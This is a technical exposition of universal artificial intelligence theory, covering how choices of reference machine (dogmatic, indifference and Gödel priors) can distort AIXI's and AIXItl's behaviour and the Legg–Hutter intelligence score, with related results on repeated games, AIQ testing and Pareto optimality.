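Agents that consider only ergodic Markov decision processes are an important exception. In an ergodic process, an agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. If a Bayesian agent's effective horizon also grows without limit, its value approaches the best possible value after every history, whatever positive prior it began with. Hutter proved this in his 2005 book. Leike extends the exception to every class of environments in which some policy achieves the same convergence from any history.

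Both conditions matter. An agent might know that the left arm gives a reward of 0.1 per step but not know what pulling the right arm does. Its prior assigns a weight of 0.95 to a process in which pulling right sends it through 1,000 rooms without reward and then back to the arms, and 0.05 to the ordinary bandit, where the right arm gives a reward of 0.9. The agent can't learn which process it is in by pulling left.

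Both processes are ergodic, but with γ = 0.99 the steps after the first 1,000 carry only about 0.004% of the remaining weight, so the corridor is almost as bad as hell. Pulling right is worth less than 0.05 and pulling left is worth 0.1, so the agent never tries the right arm. With a bounded horizon, a sufficiently long punishment always has this effect, even though the agent could recover from it.

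Now let the discount weights be γₜ = 1/t², so that the horizon grows with the agent's age. From step t onward, the next 1,000 steps carry about 1,000/(t + 1,000) of the remaining weight, which is half at step 1,000 and 1% at step 99,000. By then, the corridor would lower the agent's value by about 0.001, while a 5% chance of gaining 0.8 per step would raise it by 0.04, so the agent tries the right arm. As the horizon grows, the loss from any finite punishment shrinks in the same way.

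The exception depends on which environments the agent considers possible, so a benign real environment is not enough. The two-armed bandit at the start of this section is ergodic, but AIXI stays with the worse arm because its class also contains environments in which pulling the other arm leads to hell.

### Dogmatic players in repeated games

An agent's environment can include other agents, which brings the problem into game theory. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players in a known, infinitely repeated game approach a Nash equilibrium if their priors contain a grain of truth. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. A prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the strategies the other players use. Such priors are hard to construct because each player's best strategy depends on beliefs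 about players who are reasoning in the same way.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) constructs a large class of environments that meets the requirement. Its programs may consult a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about the output of programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. Where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction, the oracle may answer at random. The class contains all computable environments, as well as environments that include other Bayesian agents whose priors are over the same class. It also contains its own mixture, so the original proof about dogmatic priors still applies.

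They then used that proof to show that a grain of truth is not enough when the players do not know the game. Two agents play matching pennies, each choosing heads or tails in every round. Agent 1 earns 1 if the choices match, and agent 2 earns 1 if they differ. Neither knows the rules or even that there is another player.

Suppose agent 1 repeats heads, heads, tails, while agent 2 always chooses heads. Their average rewards are 2/3 and 1/3. By on-policy convergence, each agent's estimate of its own policy's value approaches a positive number, so some positive ε lies below both estimates at every step. Suitable dogmatic priors therefore keep both agents on these policies forever. The policies are not an equilibrium, because agent 1 could win every round by always choosing heads, and agent 2 could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads. Leike and colleagues conclude that, without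 further assumptions on the prior, no meaningful convergence result is possible for Bayesian agents in unknown multi-agent environments.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, a follow-up by Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), proves that Bayesian players do converge when they know the repeated game and are uncertain only about each other's strategies. The 2016 paper had presented this as an immediate consequence of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Wyeth and colleagues write that the 2016 paper had not fully correctly formulated or proved a solution to the problem, and they provide a solution with a proof.

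Knowing the rules breaks the dogma in matching pennies. A player who knows the payoffs can flip a fair coin in every round and expect 1/2, whatever the opponent does. No belief about the opponent can make departing from the dogma seem worth less than that, so agent 2 would not settle for 1/3. Each player's estimate of its own future reward is always at least 1/2, and these estimates converge to the truth. Since the two rewards add up to 1 in every round, both players must end up with about 1/2. Wyeth and colleagues find that players who discount the future heavily choose heads and tails with roughly equal probability. For unknown games, both papers obtain convergence only for agents with additional exploration.

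### What the experiments tested

Aslanides (2016) implemented a dogmatic prior in *AIXIJS*, a master's thesis supervised by Leike and Hutter that presents browser-based versions of AIXI and related agents. The agents use small classes of environments and estimate the value of each action by simulating possible futures. Most experiments take place in a maze on a 10 × 10 grid. The agent loses 1 point for each step it moves, and one square contains a dispenser that gives 100 points with probability 0.75. The agents typically run for 200 steps, with γ = 0.99, and plan six steps ahead using 600 simulated futures.

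Aslanides gave the agent a dogmatic prior under which the squares next to its starting corner were very probably traps. In a trap, the agent would lose 5 points per step forever, while waiting in the corner it lost 1 point per step. The maze contained no traps, but the agent stayed in the corner for the whole simulation, so it never tested its belief and collected no positive reward. Aslanides doesn't give the probability of a trap and omits the plot because it would be boring.

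Suppose a safe move gave the agent immediate access to the dispenser, worth about 75 points per step. Given the penalties, a far-sighted agent would stay in the corner only if it considered a trap more than roughly 95% probable. A weaker belief is enough to keep an agent there if it plans only six steps ahead, because it may not expect to reach a dispenser in that time. The demonstration therefore confirms that the mechanism works in a program, but it does not measure how much dogma an agent can overcome.

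In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) gave all their agents a uniform prior, so they did not test a dogmatic one. Their main comparison was between two classes of environments: one in which the agent knew the maze's layout and was uncertain only about the dispenser's location, and one in which it was uncertain about what each square contained. They averaged the results over 50 simulations per configuration, again on a 10 × 10 grid with a planning horizon of six steps.

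The agent explored considerably more of the maze with the less informed class. An agent that knew there was only one dispenser stopped searching once it found that dispenser, whereas the other agent still thought there were probably better dispensers elsewhere. Aslanides's thesis and the paper by Aslanides and colleagues both report this, but their results on reward differ. In the thesis, the agent earned considerably less with the less informed class, while in the paper it performed significantly better.

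The paper also illustrates a milder form of the bandit problem on a 20 × 20 grid. After exploring much of the maze, the agent settled at a mediocre dispenser in the lower part and never found a better one near the top. It had no dogmatic prior and did not believe that leaving would lead to hell.

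## How can a machine make all actions look equal, or leave AIXItl with nothing to run?

The dogmatic prior makes one policy look better than all others. In the same paper, Leike and Hutter also built a machine whose prior, the indifference prior, makes every policy look equally good. They proved that for any agent with a finite lifetime of m steps, there is a universal mixture ξ′ in which all policies are optimal. In his thesis, Leike added a third machine, aimed at AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI. It leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged but blocks the proofs that AIXItl needs before it can act.

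### Scrambling the actions

Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and let U be the old machine. The new machine U′ reads m bits, s₁ to sₘ, from the start of its random input and treats the rest as a program p for U. Before it passes an action on to U, it combines the action with the bit for that step by exclusive-or, written ⊕. The result is 0 if the two are equal and 1 if they differ:

U′(s₁…sₘp, a₁…aₜ) = U(p, (a₁⊕s₁)…(aₜ⊕sₜ)).

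U receives the agent's actual action if the bit is 0 and the other action if it is 1. After step m, U′ passes every action on unchanged. U′ is universal because putting m zeros in front of any program for U makes U′ run that program on the agent's actual actions.

In an example with a lifetime of one step, action 0 has an expected reward of 0.9 under the old mixture ξ, and action 1 has 0.1. U′ reads one random bit. Whichever action the agent takes, U receives action 0 for half of the inputs and action 1 for the other half. Both actions therefore have an expected reward of ½ · 0.9 + ½ · 0.1 = 0.5.

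The proof for m steps does the same with whole sequences of actions. It uses the definition of a universal mixture by coin flips, under which each string s of m bits has probability 2^(−m). Summing over these strings gives

ξ′(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−m) · ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ (a₁⊕s₁)…(aₘ⊕sₘ)).

As s runs through all 2^m strings, so does the scrambled sequence of actions, only in a different order. The order of the terms makes no difference to a sum, so we can write it as

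ξ′(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−m) · ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ b₁…bₘ),

where b runs through all sequences of m actions. The agent's own actions no longer appear on the right, so they have no effect on the probabilities of the first m percepts. Rewards after step m do not count, and every policy has the same value. It is the value that an agent with the old mixture would expect from choosing each action by a coin flip.

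With more than two actions, addition that wraps around replaces exclusive-or. For example, if the actions are 0, 1 and 2, a random shift of 2 turns action 1 into action 0.

### Why experience does not help

U′ uses a fresh random bit at every step, so what the agent learns about earlier bits is useless for later ones. If U′ used a single random bit for the agent's whole life, the agent could find out from a few rewards which action was which.

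Suppose the lifetime is 100 steps, and for the first 50 steps action 0 always brings a reward of 0.9 and action 1 always brings 0.1. With the old machine, AIXI would have settled on action 0 long before step 50. With U′, the same record fits a run of 50 zeros among the random bits, and the next bit is still as likely to be 1 as 0. The hypothesis that U receives the agent's real actions for all 100 steps starts with a probability of 2^(−100). After 50 steps of perfect agreement, its probability is still at most 2^(−50).

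Leike and Hutter point to a similar problem in prediction. If K(x), the length of the shortest program for a sequence x, is greater than m bits, the bound of K(x) errors allows an error at each of the first m steps. In discussing their results, *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) makes the general point that arbitrarily poor decisions do not contradict the optimality of Solomonoff's method, because its error bounds are finite but can be arbitrarily large for a particular sequence. An agent with a short life may die before such a bound helps it.

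### How fragile the tie is

Leike and Hutter call the choice of U′ unnatural because U′ has no program of length m or less. The machine must also scramble actions for the agent's whole lifetime. If an agent lives for 200 steps and its machine scrambles only the first 100 actions, the theorem fails because the later actions reach U unchanged and can differ in value.

The first 100 actions remain tied even then, because they also drop out of the sum above when we extend it to later percepts. The tie can therefore affect agents that live forever too. With γ = 0.99 and a machine that scrambles 459 actions, AIXI is indifferent for its first 459 steps, which carry just over 99% of the weight in its starting value.

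When actions tie, AIXI's choice depends on a tie-breaking rule that its definition leaves open. If the rule is to take the first action on a list, and that action is to do nothing, AIXI idles for its whole lifetime. A random rule makes it act randomly, and a rule that happened to pick good actions would make it look competent. The theorem shows only that the prior gives AIXI no reason to prefer any of these behaviors.

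A small change to the prior also breaks the tie. By the mixing lemma, 0.999ξ′ + 0.001ξ is a universal mixture. In the one-step example, it gives action 0 an expected reward of 0.5004 and action 1 an expected reward of 0.4996, so AIXI takes action 0, as it would have with the old machine. The same holds at every step of a longer life, because ξ′ adds equally to the value of every way of continuing and only ξ distinguishes between them. The dogmatic prior is much more robust, because mixing in the same amount of ξ would hardly reduce the weight of its threat.

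Exact ties make AIXI's actions hard to compute. A program that compares two values digit by digit eventually finds the larger one if they differ, but runs forever if they are equal. Leike notes that the difficulty is in determining whether actions are tied, since choosing between tied actions is easy. He avoids the problem by accepting any policy whose value is within a small margin of the best.

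*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2018) instead sets the least significant digits of every prior probability at random, so that ties have probability 0. But if an agent would otherwise be indifferent, the random digits would determine its action.

### How AIXItl chooses what to run

AIXItl searches for programs that come with a proof of how well they will do, rather than computing the value of every policy in ξ. Each program may be at most l bits long and run for at most t computing steps per time step.

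At every time step, a candidate program outputs an action and a number called its promised value, which is meant to be a lower bound on the value in ξ of following that program from then on. If these numbers weren't checked, AIXItl would choose a useless program that always printed 1. Hutter therefore requires a proof of VA(p), for "valid approximation", which is the condition that at every time step and after every history, the promised value of program p is no higher than its true value in ξ.

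The search works as follows, for a fixed formal system and a maximum proof length n:

1. Go through all proofs up to length n. Whenever one of them proves VA(p) for a program p of at most l bits, add p to the set of verified programs.
2. At each time step, run every verified program on the history so far. If a program does not finish within t steps, set its promised value to 0 and give it an arbitrary action.
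3. Take the action of the program with the highest promised value.

The winner can change from one time step to the next, so a program must be able to continue from a history that other programs produced. Hutter proved that AIXItl's promised value is always at least as high as that of any program within the limits whose VA(p) has a short enough proof. The computation per time step grows in proportion to 2^l · t. The one-time initial search for proofs of up to n bits grows in proportion to n² · 2^n, which is about 10^34 when n is 100.

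On an ordinary machine, some programs are easy to verify. A program that always outputs a value estimate of 0 satisfies VA(p) because no value is below 0. Better programs can approximate the optimal value from below for a fixed number of steps and output the result as their estimate. Hutter showed that such programs come arbitrarily close to the optimal value, and he expected AIXItl's behaviour to converge to AIXI's "in some sense" as the limits on time, length and proofs grow. He also saw that VA(p) might be true but unprovable for some efficient programs, and Leike found a machine on which it is unprovable for all of them.

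### The Gödel prior

Leike uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers, as the formal system. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that such a system, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. Let q be a program that lists the consequences of Peano arithmetic and halts if it finds a contradiction. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, q never halts, but Peano arithmetic can't prove this.

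The reference machine also runs AIXItl's candidate programs. At time step k, the new machine U′ first runs q for k steps. If q has halted by then, U′ outputs a promised value of 2, whatever program it was given. Otherwise it runs the program as U would.

Suppose q did halt after some number of steps. From the corresponding time step on, every program on U′ would promise a value of 2. No policy has a value above 1, and Peano arithmetic can prove that too, so every program would promise too much and VA(p) would be false for all of them. This reasoning is simple enough to carry out within Peano arithmetic, which therefore proves:

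if q halts, then VA(p) is false for every program p.

Equivalently, if VA(p) is true for even one program, then q never halts. A proof of VA(p) for any program would therefore give a proof that q never halts, and so that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, there is no such proof. The set of verified programs stays empty for all values of t, l and n, so AIXItl has nothing to run.

Even the program that always outputs 0 as its reward estimate fails, because although U′ never replaces that 0 with a 2, Peano arithmetic cannot prove this.

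If Peano arithmetic is consistent, as mathematicians generally assume, that replacement never happens. U′ then gives the same output as U for every program and every sequence of actions, and takes only a little longer. Programs keep their lengths and environments keep their weights, so ξ′ is the same mixture as ξ. AIXI itself, which needs no proofs, therefore has the same optimal actions with either machine. The name "Gödel prior" is a little misleading, because the prior stays the same and the change is to the machine's description, which a proof has to start from.

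For any fixed time step k, Peano arithmetic can prove that U and U′ agree. For k = 1,000,000, the proof can include a record of the first million steps of q, which shows that q has not halted by then. But VA(p) is a statement about all time steps, and no finite record of q covers them all.

AIXItl might therefore get around the machine if it required, at each time step, only a proof of the value promised at that step. Peano arithmetic could supply one, at least while the proof stayed within the length limit. Hutter considered programs that check each promised value and replace it with 0 if the check fails. He expected their construction to make VA(p) easy to prove. That no longer works on U′, because the machine could override a program's output after the check.

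Adding the consistency of Peano arithmetic as an axiom also solves the problem for this particular machine. The new, stronger system can prove that q never halts, so AIXItl can verify programs on U′ again. But the new system cannot prove its own consistency either, so one can build another machine whose q looks for contradictions in the new system. Leike notes that the argument applies to every formal system that cannot prove its own consistency. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) cite Leike's construction in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* and write that whether AIXItl can be shown to converge depends on the strength of the proof system.

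Leike considers the proof search avoidable and calls AIXItl "needlessly complicated". A program can approximate a nearly optimal policy directly, improving its answer the longer it runs, and limiting its running time gives a computable agent. Katayama's agent also avoids the proof search. It considers only environments written in languages in which every program finishes, such as typed lambda calculi, so it can compute the value of each action to any desired precision. Since neither agent searches for proofs, the Gödel prior has no proof search to block, though both agents still depend on the weights in their prior.

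### The three machines side by side

| | Dogmatic prior | Indifference prior | Gödel prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | AIXI and many other Bayesian agents | AIXI with a finite lifetime | AIXItl |
| Main assumption | The chosen policy is computable and its value in ξ stays above ε | The machine scrambles actions for the whole lifetime | The formal system is consistent and cannot prove it |
| Effect on beliefs | Departing from the policy probably leads to hell | No action affects the expected reward | None |
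| Resulting behaviour | AIXI follows the chosen policy | Any behaviour is optimal, and the tie-breaking rule decides | AIXItl has no program to run |

For agents with a finite lifetime, a dogmatic prior can leave only one policy optimal, while an indifference prior makes every policy optimal. A better tie-breaking rule could therefore help an indifferent agent, but not a dogmatic one, which never faces a tie while it follows its policy.

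AIXItl is open to all three kinds of failure. It ranks programs by proven lower bounds on their value in the universal mixture, so it inherits any bias in that mixture. Leike calls the formal system used for the proofs "another point of failure". If AIXItl runs on a dogmatic machine and its proof system is strong enough to verify good programs, then with enough time and long enough proofs, the program with the highest bound will be one that follows the dogma.

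## Can a policy's Legg–Hutter intelligence score be set at will?

You can bring a deterministic policy's Legg–Hutter score as close as you like to any number between 0 and 1 by choosing the reference machine. Leike and Hutter proved that one choice of machine gives AIXI a score near 0, and that another puts the score of "do nothing" within any chosen margin of the maximum.

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They distilled this definition from some 70 informal ones by psychologists and AI researchers, then turned it into a formula.

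### The score is a value

The score of a policy π under a universal mixture ξ is

Υ(π, ξ) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν) = V(π, ξ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments and every value is taken at the start, before any percept. The second equality holds because a policy's value in a mixture is the weighted average of its values in the separate environments. The score is therefore the expected reward of π in one particular environment, ξ. Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, proved this more generally. Under mild conditions, any measure that averages performance across environments equals performance in some single environment, up to a constant factor.

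The 2007 definition covers a slightly smaller class of environments than this one. It has no discount function and instead admits only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1.

AIXI is by definition a policy with the highest value in ξ, so it has the top score whenever the agent and the measure use the same machine. Hutter had already described this property under another name, balanced Pareto optimality. A policy π is balanced Pareto optimal if, for every other policy π̃,

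Σ w(ν) · (V(π, ν) − V(π̃, ν)) ≥ 0.

π may do worse than π̃ in some environments as long as its weighted gains in the others make up for it. The left side is Υ(π, ξ) − Υ(π̃, ξ), so the condition means that no policy has a higher score than π.

A policy that minimises expected reward, which Leike and Hutter call AIXI's twin sister, gets the lowest score. Scoring that low is as hard as scoring high, because replacing every reward r with 1 − r turns one task into the other. No policy scores exactly 0 or 1, because every policy gets full reward in the heaven environment and none in the hell environment, and both have positive weight. If heaven had weight 0.01 and hell 0.02, all scores would lie between 0.01 and 0.98.

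### Which scores a program can reach

AIXI is not computable, and no computable policy has exactly the highest or the lowest score. But computable policies come arbitrarily close to every score that any policy attains. This is because, for any deterministic policy π and margin ε, we can choose k large enough that the steps after k carry less than a fraction ε of the total discount weight. A program can store π's actions for the first k steps in a table, follow the table, and then repeat some fixed action. The program and π act identically for k steps, so their values in ξ differ by less than ε.

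A program could thus score almost as well as AIXI by memorising AIXI's early actions. This proves that such a program exists but doesn't show how to write one. With γ = 0.99, a margin of 0.01 and two possible percepts, the table would have 2^459 − 1 entries, and someone would first have to work out which actions AIXI takes.

The attainable scores can have a wide gap between them. Leike and Hutter take an environment ν in which the first action decides everything: action α leads to heaven and action β to hell. They use the mixture

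ξ′ = 0.999ν + 0.001ξ,

which is universal by the mixing lemma. A policy that starts with α scores above 0.999, and one that starts with β scores below 0.001. No deterministic policy scores anything in between.

Leike points out that a policy that chooses at random can reach any score between the two extremes by following the best policy with the right probability and the worst one otherwise. The random choice happens once, before the first step, but a policy in this theory is only a rule from histories to action probabilities, so it cannot remember the result. Alexander and colleagues get around this with a combined policy that uses the actions in the history. At each step, it calculates how probable it is that each component policy would have taken those actions, and weights the components' next actions accordingly. They prove that its score is exactly the weighted average of the components'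 scores.

### A bad machine for the agent

AIXI and the intelligence measure can use different universal Turing machines. Suppose the measure keeps the mixture ξ while AIXI plans with another mixture, ξ′. In a corollary titled "Some AIXIs are Stupid", Leike and Hutter proved that for every ε > 0 there is a ξ′ that makes AIXI's score under ξ less than ε above the minimum.

The proof combines two earlier results. First, computable policies come arbitrarily close to every attainable score, so some computable policy π scores within ε/2 of the minimum. Second, a dogmatic prior for π makes AIXI's starting value differ from π's by less than ε/2 in every environment. This includes the mixture ξ, in which a policy's starting value is its score, so AIXI scores less than ε above the minimum.

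For example, if the lowest score is 0.02 and ε is 0.01, this AIXI scores below 0.03. With γ = 0.99, it has to copy the bad policy for 528 steps. The same agent has the top score under its own mixture ξ′.

### A rigged measure

Now let AIXI keep ξ and change the measure. Let a₁ be AIXI's first action, and let ν be an environment in which a₁ leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. The new measure uses

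ξ′ = (1 − ε)ν + εξ.

AIXI earns no reward in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its score is at most ε. Any policy that starts differently from AIXI scores at least 1 − ε.

The environment ν depends only on the first action, a₁, so it does not have to predict AIXI. If there are two possible actions, there are two candidates for ν, both with very short programs, and one of them is right even if nobody knows which.

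Leike and Hutter also proved that for any computable policy π and any ε > 0, there is a mixture ξ′ under which π scores within ε of the maximum. This holds even if π always does nothing. To prove it, they use the dogmatic prior for π again, this time to define the intelligence measure. AIXI with ξ′ has the highest score under ξ′, and its value differs from π's by less than ε in every environment, including ξ′ itself.

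A policy's score can be close to the maximum and still be low. Suppose that doing nothing scores 0.2 under ξ. Leike's version of the dogmatic prior penalizes only deviations from doing nothing, so that score stays at exactly 0.2 while the maximum falls to about 0.2.

A simpler environment raises the score itself. If π's first action leads to heaven in an environment with weight 1 − ε, then π scores at least 1 − ε, which is within ε of the highest possible score because no score reaches 1. This works even if π is not computable. But it gives the same credit to every policy with the same first action, whereas the dogmatic prior rewards only those that keep acting like π.

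### Placing a policy at any chosen score

The mixing lemma also yields every score in between. The following derivation goes beyond the published corollaries. Take any deterministic policy π, a rational number r between 0 and 1, and an agent with at least three actions. Let ρ be the environment in which

- π's first action leads to a reward of 1 with probability r at every step, and 0 otherwise
- another first action leads to heaven
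- every remaining first action leads to hell.

Whatever π does after its first action, its value in ρ is r. Under the mixture ξ′ = (1 − ε)ρ + εξ, its score is

Υ(π, ξ′) = (1 − ε) · r + ε · Υ(π, ξ) = r + ε · (Υ(π, ξ) − r).

Both Υ(π, ξ) and r lie between 0 and 1, so the new score is within ε of r. If the policy of doing nothing scored 0.2 before and ε is 0.01, setting r to 0.05, 0.5 or 0.95 changes its score to 0.0515, 0.497 or 0.9425.

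Because of the two other kinds of first action, some policies still score at least 0.99 and others at most 0.01. Doing nothing scores 0.497, which is near the middle of that range.

### How far a score can fall

No universal machine can remove the old environments altogether, which limits the damage. Suppose that ξ′ gives every environment at least a share c of its weight in ξ. Values are never negative, so

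Υ(π, ξ′) ≥ c · Υ(π, ξ).

If a k-bit compiler runs the old machine's programs on the new machine, then c is at least 2^(−k). With a one-bit compiler, a policy that scored 0.8 still scores at least 0.4. Lowering that score below 0.01 requires a compiler of at least seven bits.

Legg and Hutter noted in 2007 that changing the machine alters the weights by at most a constant factor. They wrote that this gives some protection, but that the relative intelligence of agents can still change. A difference of one bit in program length can be enough to reverse the order of two policies. Suppose the policies take different first actions and score 0.8 and 0.4. If ξ is mixed half and half with an environment that sends the better policy to hell (reward 0 forever) and the other to heaven (maximum reward forever), their scores become 0.4 and 0.7. Neither score is less than half its original value, which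 is the lower limit for a one-bit change.

### Hibbard's criticism

Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the machine's complexity, for example by counting its states and symbols. They also reported that the ranking of simple agents by score was not particularly sensitive to natural choices of machine. Bill Hibbard replied that a constraint on the machine is necessary. His *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008) proved that for any environment μ and any ε there is a universal machine on which every agent's score lies between V/2 and V/2 + ε, where V is that agent's value in μ.

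Hibbard's machine is similar to the ones in Leike and Hutter's proofs. It computes μ when given the one-bit program 1. A program that begins with n + 1 zeros runs on an old universal machine, and all other programs run forever without producing anything. The shortest program for μ is one bit long, so μ has weight 1/2, and all other environments together have weight less than ε once n is large enough. The mixing lemma allows a weight of 1 − ε instead of 1/2 because it doesn't require an environment's weight to be set by its shortest program.

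Hibbard also anticipated the result about a rigged measure in a note. For any number of steps n, some environment gives AIXI a reward of 0 at each step and gives another agent a reward of 1. A universal Turing machine that gives this environment enough weight can make the other agent score higher than AIXI. Hibbard's argument uses a table of AIXI's possible behaviour over n steps, while Leike and Hutter's uses only its first action.

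Removing all bias would make the score useless. Hibbard considered finite environments that never return to an earlier state, and gave equal weight to all those with the same number of states. Every agent then has the same score, the average of the possible rewards, because it meets each state at most once and cannot use what it has seen to predict the next reward. For any environment whose next reward is 1, there is another, identical up to then, whose next reward is 0. A measure can distinguish between agents only if its weights favour environments whose past helps to predict their future.

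Hibbard thought it would be interesting to find a universal machine that gives all agents nearly the same score. Hibbard's construction does this if μ is heaven, since every score then lies between 0.5 and 0.5 + ε. For agents with a finite lifetime, Leike and Hutter's indifference prior makes all scores exactly equal.

The short version that Hibbard presented at a 2009 conference proposes basing the machine on an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, so that likely environments resemble the physical world. It also keeps an objection to favoring short programs, which its reviewers had discouraged him from including. Favoring short programs makes sense when the programs are answers, because simpler answers are better. But in an intelligence test the programs are the questions, and longer ones are harder, so arguably they should count for more. Hibbard's journal article *Bias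 and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* repeats the case for constraining the machine.

Simple environments dominate the score on any machine. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, observes that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine the score almost completely, even though almost all environments are more complex. Hibbard had warned that a few lucky early actions in simple environments could therefore let a less intelligent agent outscore a more intelligent one.

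### Practical versions of the score

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, but it can be estimated. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) built a test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). It generates programs from random symbols, runs the agent in the environment each program computes, and averages the total rewards. Short programs come up more often, so the average needs no further weights.

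To estimate Legg–Hutter intelligence in practice, Legg and Veness had to pick a reference machine. They noted that a machine resembling the list-based language Lisp would favour environments that lists describe compactly, while one resembling Prolog would favour logical rules. A machine modelled on the real world would make the scores more relevant but would be much harder to develop. They chose BF, a minimal language with eight symbols, and added an instruction that writes a random symbol. Each program may compute for 1,000 steps per cycle, and about 90% of programs stay within that limit.

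In most of their tests, Legg and Veness used 10,000 sampled programs per agent. With episodes of 100,000 steps, the agents ranked as expected. An agent that acted at random scored zero, and one that mostly repeated the action with the best average reward did better. Three increasingly sophisticated learning algorithms scored higher still, and MC-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI, scored highest. With shorter episodes, all scores fell, and MC-AIXI lost ground to the others because it learns slowly.

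Legg and Veness then varied the machine slightly. They tried tapes with 2, 10 and 20 symbols instead of 5, used more cells for observations, swapped the order of observation and reward in the output, and raised the computation limit. More symbols and more observation cells slowed learning, but the results were qualitatively the same. This is only modest evidence that the results don't depend on the machine, because every variant still ran BF programs. Legg and Veness called this dependence perhaps the most worrying potential problem with the score and acknowledged that they had tried only one machine, though they took some comfort in its being the first they tried.

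They also expected AIXI to score highly on any machine if it could first train on samples from the test. The measure rigged against AIXI's first action allows no such training, so AIXI must rely on its prior alone.

Later work has mostly changed the agents. Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, repeated the AIQ test with varied sets of actions and observations. The results for the simpler agents agreed well with the original ones, but those for MC-AIXI did not. Vadinský and Zeman (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, tested agents based on deep reinforcement learning, and Vadinský and Dvorák (2025), in *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, added another. No published study appears to compare the same agents on two quite different reference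 machines, so the effect of a natural change of machine remains unmeasured.

### What symmetry fixes

In the AIQ test, the first bit of each program decides whether all rewards change sign. Random behaviour then scores zero, because its rewards in each environment are cancelled by those in the reversed one. In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) made this symmetry a general requirement on the universal Turing machine.

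Alexander and Hutter allow rewards between −1 and 1. Every environment and every agent has a dual, which treats rewards as punishments and punishments as rewards. A machine is symmetric if the shortest programs for an environment and for its dual always have the same length. Alexander and Hutter showed how to make any universal machine symmetric, given a suitable encoding of histories. Each program on the new machine begins with POS or NEG. After POS, the machine runs the rest of the program as before, and after NEG, it reverses the signs of the rewards in the history, runs the rest, and reverses the signs of the rewards in the output.

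On a symmetric machine, an agent's dual has the same score with the opposite sign. An agent that ignores rewards, such as one that does nothing, is its own dual, so its score must be 0. Symmetry therefore rules out some of the rigging that is possible on other machines, such as giving every agent a positive score by favouring an environment whose total reward is 1 regardless of what the agent does.

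Even on a symmetric machine, a policy that does nothing can score within ε of the maximum. An environment whose reward is always 0 is its own dual, so the machine can weight it as heavily as one likes, bringing every policy's score close to 0.

The scores of policies that respond to rewards can still be manipulated. For example, one environment gives a reward of 0.01 after the agent's first action, then 0.9 if the agent repeats that action or −0.9 if it switches. All later rewards are 0. The dual environment reverses the sign of every reward.

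| Policy | Total in the environment | Total in its dual |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat after 0.01, switch after −0.01 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Switch after 0.01, repeat after −0.01 | −0.89 | −0.91 |
| Always repeat | 0.91 | −0.91 |

A symmetric machine that heavily weights this pair scores the policy in the top row far above the policy below it. Switching which response earns 0.9 gives another symmetric machine, which reverses the ranking. The policy that always repeats ignores rewards, so its totals cancel under both machines.

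Alexander and Hutter suggest further symmetries, such as requiring that a machine treat environments alike if they differ only in the names of the actions. That would not help here, because renaming the actions does not change whether an action is repeated.

A weaker form of symmetry requires only that every agent that is its own dual score 0. Alexander and colleagues proved that this weaker form implies the stronger one. An even mixture of an agent and its dual is its own dual, so it scores 0. That score is the average of the two agents' scores, so one must be the negative of the other.

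Even the sign of a score can be impossible to compute. Alexander and Hutter describe a symmetric machine that favours an environment and its dual in which the agent may enter the code of a program. The agent's total reward is positive if that program eventually halts and negative if it runs forever. A method for finding the sign of every agent's score for this machine would therefore solve the halting problem, which no computer can do. It is not known whether the sign is computable for some other symmetric machine.

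## Why is every policy Pareto optimal, whichever machine is chosen?

The Legg–Hutter score depends on how much weight the reference machine gives each environment. Pareto optimality compares policies without using any weights, so the choice of machine cannot affect it. But Leike and Hutter proved that every policy, including one that does nothing, is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

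A rival policy π̃ dominates a policy π in a class of environments if

- V(π̃, ν) ≥ V(π, ν) for every environment ν in the class, and
- V(π̃, ρ) > V(π, ρ) for at least one environment ρ in the class.

All these values are for the start, before the agent receives any percept. One policy dominates another if switching to it raises the agent's expected reward in at least one environment in the class and lowers it in none. A policy is Pareto optimal in the class if no other policy dominates it.

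### Hutter's theorem

Hutter (2002) proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that a policy with the highest value in a mixture is Pareto optimal if every environment in the class has positive weight. AIXI is such a policy, so it is Pareto optimal.

Suppose π has the highest value in ξ, but a rival policy dominates it, doing at least as well in every environment and better in some environment ρ. A policy's value in ξ is the weighted sum Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν). Every term of the rival's sum is at least as large as the matching term of π's, and the term for ρ is larger because w(ρ) is positive, however small. The rival therefore has a higher value in ξ than π, which contradicts the assumption.

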